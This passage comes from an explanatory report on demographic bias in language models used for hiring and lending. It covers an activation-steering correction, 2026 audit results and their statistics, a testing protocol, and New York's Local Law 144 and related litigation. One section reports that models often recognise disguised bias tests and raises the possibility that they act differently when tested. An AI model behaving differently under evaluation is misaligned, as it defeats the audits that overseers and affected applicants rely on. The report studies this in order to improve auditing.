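Here v is the original activation, a list of numbers, and v′ is the corrected one. The sum covers two directions, u_d, one for race and one for gender. v · u_d measures the activation's position along a direction, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose prompts about White people average 2 along the race direction and prompts about Black people average 6, so the midpoint is 4. A CV at 5.5 moves down to 4 and one at 2.5 moves up to 4, while everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The program repeats this at every layer and for every token.

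With the Meta details, the average race gap fell below one point in all four open models. The researchers report that the remaining bias was under 2.5 points in every test, but this holds only for averages over the four instructions. Gemma 3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. Even with this method, the bank would have to test the exact prompt it uses.

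Two of the models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 2 27B's by 0.5, while Gemma 3 27B's fell by 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. A simpler method that set the position along each direction to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because zero was far from any value they normally produced.

A more serious side effect was that the correction changed how many people got interviews. With the Meta details, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias. But 67% is higher than either racial group's original rate with Gemma, and 32.9% is lower than either group's with Mistral, so the correction also changed how readily the models accepted candidates in general. An employer would have to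 check that the corrected model still chose suitable people.

Equal averages can hide other problems. *DSO* (2025), a paper on a related method, found that existing techniques of this kind reduced models' average tendency to follow gender stereotypes but often worsened bias within particular occupations. If a model prefers men both as doctors, which fits the stereotype, and as nurses, which goes against it, the two biases can cancel out in that average.

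This correction requires access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that define it. A bank that runs Mistral on its own servers could make the correction itself, but one that rents Claude or GPT would need the supplier to offer it. Retraining the model on examples of fair decisions might also work, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test that, as one of them acknowledged in a reply to their post.

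### How far the results apply

The preference for Black and female candidates probably comes at least partly from training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found the same preferences and a penalty for disabled candidates. It traced both to alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Alignment shifted the model's internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, and its representations of race and gender towards higher odds. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes another audit in which models rated women and people of colour above White men, and raises the possibility that developers had overcorrected.

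The direction of bias can differ in other parts of a hiring system. Many employers first use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to find the CVs most similar to a job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which such models favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the favoured group depended on the model. A Mistral model most often favoured White men, and a Cohere model White women.

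They also found that adding ten typing errors or changing the line breaks could sometimes remove about as many CVs from a shortlist as changing the candidate's race or gender. Some of what looks like discrimination may therefore be a general sensitivity to small changes. The candidate loses the interview either way, but a bank needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

Karvonen and Marks tested models that are now at least a year and a half old. They compared two races and two genders, but did not look at age, disability or other ethnic groups. The prompts said much more about the company's culture than about the job. When a reader objected to this, one of the researchers explained that the CVs covered such a wide range of IT work that most would have been a poor match for any specific vacancy.

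A full job description might well change the results. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash detailed project briefs and found little discrimination on average, although the model weighed the same qualifications differently for different groups. The two newer OpenAI models that showed no significant bias in Ul Haq and colleagues' test were also given job descriptions.

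## Audits that find no demographic gap and how to design the test

Several audits from 2026 found little or no difference in how newer language models treat demographic groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models and found no reliable gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons. An employer who read only that paper might decide to stop testing for disparity.

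The two researchers took 36 invented files from *AgentFairBench*, 12 each for hiring, lending and emergency triage. They presented each file under 40 different names, five for each sex in each of four ethnic groups. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. Each model rated the files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four.

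The 36 comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men, in each field and each format. If no real differences existed, about two of the 36 would still look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple tests. After the correction, none of the differences was significant. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points below the rate for White ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points below to 0.2 above.

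### What a null result can rule out

A test can also miss a gap because it is too weak. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and ran the same analysis on them. On the study's scale, it estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval that included zero, so the analysis could easily miss a gap that small. This check tests only the statistical analysis, not whether the models picked up the ethnic associations of the names, which the researchers didn't measure.

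Their stronger evidence is an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out a gap of a stated size. The researcher chooses a margin beforehand and then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier audit of charity appeals, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. In hiring, their data limited any difference for Black names to 0.084 points and 0.052 places. To get the ranking result, they had to collect 12,000 more ranked files after seeing that the first estimate was too imprecise. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the earlier audit.

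Those margins can show that an earlier result didn't carry over to hiring. The bank instead needs a margin based on how large a gap in approvals would be unacceptable.

An audit of pain treatment shows how much a null result can vary within one paper. American doctors have long given minority patients less pain treatment than White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same pattern in 17 models, run in 24 configurations. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

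There is good evidence that any gap in pain ratings is tiny. On 50 cases written by a clinician for an earlier study, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker. A first study with six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients would get a strong opioid, which is larger than any average gap Karvonen and Marks reported. The 50 cases ruled out a gap of ten percentage points in how often an opioid was offered for all but nine of the 238 comparisons.

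The six-case study was weak even though it collected thousands of responses. Asking a model 60 times about the same six patients measures its behavior on those six precisely but gives little evidence about other patients. When Young and Matthews treated each case as one observation, they tested significance by reversing the sign of each case's difference in every possible combination. Six cases have only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for seven comparisons with White men required a p-value below about 0.007, so no gap, however large, could have been statistically significant.

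In the pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. An audit that kept those descriptions would have found equal treatment without testing the models' judgment.

### The small preference that larger samples detect

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each, enough to detect gaps below one percentage point. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, approved applicants with White names 2.1 points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

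The other audits show slight signs of the same preference. Before correction, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested rated Black names about 0.05 points higher than White ones in both hiring and lending. In the pain study, six differences remained significant after a correction applied within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. *AgentFairBench* ran its own tests on four models, and four of its 34 results remained significant after correction. Those four results were all in hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

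These findings are not independent, because Vohra and Ravikiran borrowed their files from *AgentFairBench* and many models learn from similar data. Still, the findings suggest that the newer models have a small preference, rather than none, in the direction that Karvonen and Marks found. A gap of half a percentage point would affect one applicant in 200, so the bank might reasonably tolerate it but not a gap of ten points.

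*AgentFairBench* also corrects a mistake in its own first draft that other auditors could easily repeat. The draft divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two identical runs. The result, about 2.4, looked like substantial bias, but nearly all of it was due to chance, because six random numbers usually spread more widely than two. Two dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4.1. For bell-shaped noise, the ratio is 2.25. A bank that compares six groups should compare their spread with that of six identical runs.

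### Question format, list position and recognising a test

The margins come from a charity audit, Lukk (2026), *FairFund-Bench*, which tested 14 models on 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points above White ones. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places below White ones and showed no effect for Black claimants. Lukk argues that such differences in format explain why earlier audits disagreed about the direction of bias.

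Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. When they gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models, the estimates were in the same direction as his but too imprecise to confirm his result. The reversal may therefore depend on something about charity appeals. It may also depend on whether a model has to rank the files without ties, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them.

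Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among four claimants. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. When each claimant also had a different story, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of the $2,500 each would get from an equal split. Part of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Random variation could therefore only increase the average, and there is no such variation when a model splits the money equally.

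One explanation for the equal shares is that the models detect a bias test and show less bias than they otherwise would. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one file under names from different ethnic groups, and the models ranked all four equally every time. But the models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may simply be how the models respond to otherwise identical files.

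The researchers also asked the models, in a separate session, what the request had been for. Answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the ethnic comparisons and 89% of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the four files differed in quality, and to zero for single files. The results were very different when the question was multiple choice. Given the option "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 70% of the disguised ethnic comparisons and 74% of similar groups that contained no ethnic contrast.

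The bank should therefore send each copy of the file in its own prompt, mixed in with its ordinary applications, so that the model can't compare the copies.

When an employer ranks several candidates in one prompt, the order of the list also affects the ranking. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first file gained 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the data weren't sufficient to establish which effect was really larger. If an employer lists candidates alphabetically, people with names early in the alphabet get this advantage every time, and initials are not spread evenly across ethnic groups. Shuffling the list for each run removes the pattern.

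### Equal averages and unstable individual decisions

Groups can fare equally well on average even when decisions about individuals depend on trivial details. Priest (2026) measured both in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using complaints about American financial companies. Two OpenAI models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that imitated writers of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and the decision model JEV then decided whether the customer should get money, some other correction or nothing.

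Across 1,000 complaints, versions written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status writers did slightly better, but no gap in the share awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. With GPT-5 mini, 23% of the complaints were awarded money in some styles but not in others. As in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, these changes largely cancel out in the group averages.

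The rates of disagreement look low partly because the systems rarely award money. GPT-4o mini did so in 8.6% of cases. If it had ignored the complaints and awarded money at random at that rate, two versions would have disagreed 15.7% of the time. The actual figure was 3.8%, about a quarter of that.

Wording doesn't account for all of this disagreement. When Priest later sent identical texts to GPT-4o mini again, 2.8% of its three-way decisions changed. Some of the rewrites also altered facts. Two other models checked a sample for important changes, and one flagged 3.3% of it while the other flagged 11.7%. But excluding the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o mini's disagreement only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

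Priest then had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o mini's gaps for education and social status by about 90% but reversed two of JEV's gaps. The rewriting didn't make either system's decisions clearly more consistent. The bank should therefore report gaps between groups separately from changes in individual decisions, because fixing one may not improve the other.

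A low flip rate doesn't prove that groups are treated equally. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had 11 models decide invented cases in ten fields. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average, compared with about 5% for trivial edits such as different punctuation. They conclude that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. But a flip rate counts changes in both directions. Trivial edits that flip 5% of decisions evenly leave the average approval rate unchanged, while a name change that flips 2%, always against one group, lowers that group's approval rate by two percentage points.

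In the same study, changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since an investor has reason to trust a bank's leading analyst more than a hobbyist's blog. When the model extracted the facts and fixed rules made the decision, the flip rate fell in seven of nine models. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

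### Whether context still amplifies bias

None of these results directly contradicts Karvonen and Marks, whose paper *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also found almost no racial gap with bare prompts. Most of the newer audits used prompts of that kind. Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions were a few sentences long, named no employer and asked only for numbers. The prompts in the first part of the pain study contained a short description of the patient. Gao and colleagues used slightly more realistic prompts that gave the company's name, the job title and the location, but did not describe the job or the company's culture.

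*AgentFairBench* varied its prompts, asking models to decide at once, to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether they wanted more information. The disparity did not grow steadily as the procedure became more elaborate. But every version was a single request, no tools ran, and none of the additions described an employer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of company details or about agents that look things up.

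Of the 2026 studies, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* comes closest to a new test of context. It changed the wording of job adverts and found that phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered non-White candidates' scores, while words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores. This supports the claim that context matters, but only for six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the ones most companies rent. The prompts also stated each candidate's race or sex outright. In the test on women, the job titles changed along with the wording, so the models may have been reacting to "Regional Director" rather than to the adjectives.

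Newer models may well behave differently. In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no detectable gap in 2026. In other 2026 studies, Ul Haq and colleagues found no significant bias in two recent OpenAI models, but Arcuschin and colleagues still found it in most of the models they tested.

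There is good evidence that context amplifies bias in some models from 2024 and 2025, but it is still unclear whether it does so in current ones. The bank can test its own model for this effect by running the same pairs of files with a bare prompt and with the prompt it actually uses.

### A protocol for the bank

1. Test the configuration that makes the real decisions. In the pain study, a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on a local computer recommended the high opioid dose for White men in 6% of its answers. A less compressed copy from a rented service did so in 31%. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause, but an audit of one copy would clearly say little about the other.

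2. Use the real prompt and real files, with new names. The bank can take old applications, remove anything that identifies the applicant, and send both copies separately by the normal route. It should include plenty of files near the cut-off. If the model approves 99% of a group, there is almost no room for another group to do better.

3. Use several names for each group, and give every group the same files. One of the pain study's two White male names, Greg Baker, received lower pain ratings from Gemma than any of the other 15 names. With that name alone, the model would have appeared to favour every other group. Vohra and Ravikiran made a scheduling mistake in a side test that gave Black names weaker applications on average, which created an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. It disappeared when they dealt out the files evenly.

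4. Run each copy at least three times and measure the noise floor. *AgentFairBench* calculates that 36 files with three runs per name would almost always detect a shift in one group's scores half as large as the run-to-run noise. The floor and the name test must treat randomness in the same way. In the pain study, changing the patient's stated identity altered Gemma's opioid decision 5.7% of the time when both runs used the same seed, against 17.9% for identical prompts with different seeds. With different seeds for both, the figures were 19.3% and 17.9%.

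5. Include a planted control. In a separate batch, the bank can add a recent missed payment to one copy of each file. If approvals don't fall, the model is ignoring the file or the test is broken. Priest made complaints stronger or weaker in this way, and the difference in outcomes was at least 49 times as large as the same system's biggest style gap.

6. Decide in advance what gap would matter, and calculate whether the test can detect it. Otherwise, a small test that finds nothing will look like good news.

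### The amplification test on 1,000 pairs

Suppose the bank makes one counterfactual pair from each of 1,000 applications. It runs the pairs with a bare prompt, then with its real prompt, which adds a page about the bank and its lending policy. In each run, the gap depends only on the pairs whose two copies get different answers.

| Prompt | Only first group's copy approved | Only second group's copy approved | Gap | 95% interval |
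|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 20 | 10 | 1 point | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| Rich | 105 | 15 | 9 points | 6.9 to 11.1 |

If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of pairs, the gap is (b − c)/n. Its standard error is:

SE = √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n)

The standard error is √((0.120 − 0.0081)/1000), or 1.06 percentage points, for the rich prompt and 0.55 points for the bare prompt. The amplification is 9 − 1, or 8 points. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(1.06² + 0.55²), or 1.19 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 1.19, or about 5.7 to 10.3 points, so the added context has almost certainly widened the gap.

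The estimates are not independent, because the same files produced both. The bank can account for this by subtracting each pair's bare result from its rich result and calculating the standard error from those differences. If all 30 pairs that split with the bare prompt split the same way with the rich one, then the rich prompt adds 85 pairs that favour the first group and 5 that favour the second. The amplification is still 8 points, but the interval narrows to between 6.2 and 9.8.

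With a noise floor of 3%, noise alone would split about 30 pairs in 1,000, usually about half in each direction. A split as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so that split alone is weak evidence of bias. Noise can't plausibly explain a split of 105 to 15. If it produced all 15 of the splits in favour of the second group, it probably produced about 15 in the other direction too, which leaves about 90 that the names caused.

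The smallest gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √(q / n)

Here q is the share of pairs that split. If q is 3%, the bank could reliably detect a gap of 1.5 points with 1,000 pairs, but would need about 2,350 to detect a gap of one point. The smallest detectable amplification is 2.8 times its standard error, or about 3.3 points. An equivalence test can still be useful when the gap isn't significant. The 90% interval for the bare gap runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so a bank could conclude that the gap was acceptably small if it had set a margin of two points, but not if it had set a margin of one.

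All these figures assume that each pair comes from a different application. If the bank had made 1,000 pairs by putting 20 pairs of names on each of 50 applications, the intervals would probably be too narrow. In that case, it should calculate the average gap for each application and treat the 50 averages as the data.

The bank should also report the amplification as a difference rather than a ratio, because a ratio can change greatly when the bare gap is small. Here the rich gap is nine times the bare one. If the bare counts had been 16 and 14, the ratio would have been 45, although the difference would have risen only from 8 points to 8.8. Vohra and Ravikiran had planned to report such a ratio between disguised and obvious tests, but couldn't calculate it because the models tied every file in the obvious tests.

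An 8-point amplification doesn't show which part of the context caused it. The bank should first compare the approval rates under the two prompts, because stricter selection alone can widen a gap. It can then remove one part of the added page at a time, such as the description of the bank's culture, and rerun the same pairs.

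## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain AI tools to choose among job applicants to get an outside bias audit every year and publish a summary. Without such a rule, an employer could run every disparity test described so far and keep the results to itself. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. At the time, no other government had required bias audits of commercial software.

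The law covers only hiring and promotion, so it does not apply to loans. It could apply to the bank if the bank used a model to screen applicants for a job at a New York office.

### What an employer has to do

An employer can use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The auditor can't have helped make, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit compares how often the tool selects men and women, members of seven racial and ethnic groups, and people in each combination of sex and group. The employer then posts the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data.

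At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation.

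The law imposes no consequences for a bad audit result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms this in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer could publish figures showing that its tool selects women a third as often as men and keep using the tool, unless a different law prohibited it.

### How human discretion takes a tool outside the law

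The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

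Suppose an employer gives each applicant up to 33 points for an AI score, 33 for a skills test and 34 for an interview. The tool appears to be exempt because the AI score doesn't outweigh either of the other criteria. If the employer moved two points from the interview to the AI score, the AI score would carry the most weight and the tool would need an audit, although the change would make little difference to applicants. The tool would also need an audit if it rejected people before anyone read their CVs, even if recruiters chose freely among the rest.

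In most hiring, a recruiter sees a ranking, reads some of the CVs and decides without using a points system, and nobody can measure how much the ranking influenced her. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser set their audits aside after the 2023 rule, on the grounds that people were sufficiently involved.

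This exemption makes sense only if human discretion protects applicants. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants were free to ignore the AI's advice but largely copied its bias. An employer whose recruiters behave the same way could say that a person made every decision and avoid publishing any audit results.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

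impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

American agencies have traditionally judged such ratios by the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

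| Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Gap | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 10 points | 0.75 | Fails |
| 51% | 60% | 9 points | 0.85 | Passes |

The two gaps are almost the same size, but only the first fails. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants, which affects whether chance could explain a gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error of the nine-point gap is √(0.51 × 0.49/1000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1000), or 2.2 points. The gap is about four times that, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 20,000 tests. Ninety more people from group A would have advanced at group B's rate, but the tool would still pass if the employer looked only at the ratio.

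When a group is small, one person's result can make the ratio fail. In an example from DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) and 52.2% of White men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. Omitting it avoids a misleading figure but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

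When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. (They worked at Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.) If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. The published ratio would still be 1.00 if the employer interviewed only the top 20 scorers and all of them were men.

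### How many employers published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Some of the others may have used no covered tool, decided that their tool was exempt or sent notices by email. Others may have completed an audit and withheld it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

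An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to withhold it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio would help the people suing.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, including audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

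That is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The top group in each set has a ratio of 1 by definition, which leaves 20. If each of those had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias if the group is small.

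Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

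### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes how the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, phoned in test complaints to the city's 311 line and rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

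Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 had published bias audits, so neither figure includes employers that hadn't.

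DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is unconvincing, because the agency relied mainly on complaints and most of the test complaints got lost. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints.

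Enforcement may become stricter under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who took office in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to DCWP's staff of 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that relying on an algorithm doesn't excuse a company that breaks the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

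However, the definition of a covered tool will probably stay the same. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the period to June 2027, lists changes to rules in other areas but none to the rules on hiring tools. A larger staff can find more missing notices, but it will still struggle to prove that a ranking outweighed a recruiter's judgment.

### What a valid audit can miss

Normally the auditor must use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. These records have an advantage over tests with invented files because they reflect the prompts and settings that employers actually used. But the rules let an auditor pool records from many employers, even if those employers were hiring for different jobs. An employer new to the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records.

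Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. The auditor pools these records with those of other employers, whose tools select half of 4,900 men and half of 4,900 women. The overall rates are 50.2% for men and 49.6% for women, and the published ratio is 0.99. Each employer that supplied records could post that figure.

Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted an audit. They also found identical results in audits posted by different companies. An auditor who lacks enough historical data may use test data instead, and DCWP sets no standards for it. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit couldn't have revealed anything about the tool.

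The rules don't require the auditor to record the prompt or the model version. Without version numbers, Gerchick's team couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. The rules also don't specify when an update requires a new audit. An employer could get an audit in January, switch to a new model in February, add a page about company culture to the prompt in March, and rely on the January audit for the rest of the year.

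In Karvonen and Marks's results, Mistral would pass the four-fifths rule with one prompt and fail it with another. With the bare prompt, the model accepted about 87% of candidates, with a race gap of 1.9 percentage points, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. With the details about Meta, it accepted about 40% and the gap was 11.6 points. The two groups' acceptance rates were therefore roughly 34% and 46%, which gives a ratio of about 0.75.

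A yearly audit might detect the second result if all the data came from one employer that used that prompt all year. But it couldn't show that the prompt was the cause, because it compares all applicants regardless of their qualifications. A low ratio might mean that one group had less experience, and a ratio near 1 might hide a bias against better-qualified candidates. A test with counterfactual pairs can separate these explanations, and the employer can repeat it after every change. Once there are enough historical data, this test can't replace the legal audit, but an employer can do both.

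*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave it unclear whether the audit covers only the software or the whole decision process. An audit of the software alone would miss any bias that recruiters add.

### Mobley v. Workday

The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Age is central to the best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which supplies many large employers. Every employer rejected him, often within hours, and he sued Workday itself.

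In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley's claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated screening to it. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* reports that the court rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency. If the agent theory succeeds, vendors could be directly liable for discrimination, whereas Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies.

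In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 across the country to join the case. In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. After that ruling the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers*, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

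### The federal retreat and the new state laws

Employers can break American discrimination law without intending to. If a warehouse hires only people taller than 180 cm, it will reject far more women than men. This effect is called disparate impact. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits it unless the employer shows that the requirement is job-related and necessary for the business. The impact ratio is one way to look for disparate impact.

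In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025. None of this repealed Title VII, so applicants can still sue, and a future administration could resume enforcement.

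Several states have moved in the opposite direction. New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025, and New Jersey adopted regulations on it the same month. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) and National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI/ADMT Use* describe other state rules, which stood as follows in late 2026:

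| State | Status | Main effect on employers |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since October 2025 | Regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | An employer's use of AI must not have a discriminatory effect |
| Colorado | Due on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended enforcement | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions and human review on request |
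| Connecticut | Notice to applicants from October 2027 | Employers can't use the technology as a defence, but courts may consider bias testing |

California also passed the No Robo Bosses Act in September 2026. From July 2027 it will require human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone furthest, requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems and to assess those systems' risks. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. The court suspended enforcement, and in May the state replaced the law before it took effect, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

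The new law is narrower. An employer that used a covered system to reject an applicant must explain the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and employers get 60 days to fix violations that can be fixed. The suspension will continue until the court rules on xAI's request for a longer block, which is due within 28 days after the state adopts its final regulations.

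Colorado now has the same difficulty as New York City in deciding which tools its law covers. The law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision, and businesses and consumer groups asked at an October hearing what that means.

### Whether employers should be liable for outcomes

There is a strong case for basing AI liability on outcomes because intent is hard to detect. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the models' explanations gave no sign of racial bias even when their decisions changed with the applicant's name. An applicant would therefore have little evidence of intent, but could point to unequal results without knowing how the model works. Liability also gives employers a reason to test after each change of model or prompt, whereas Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year.

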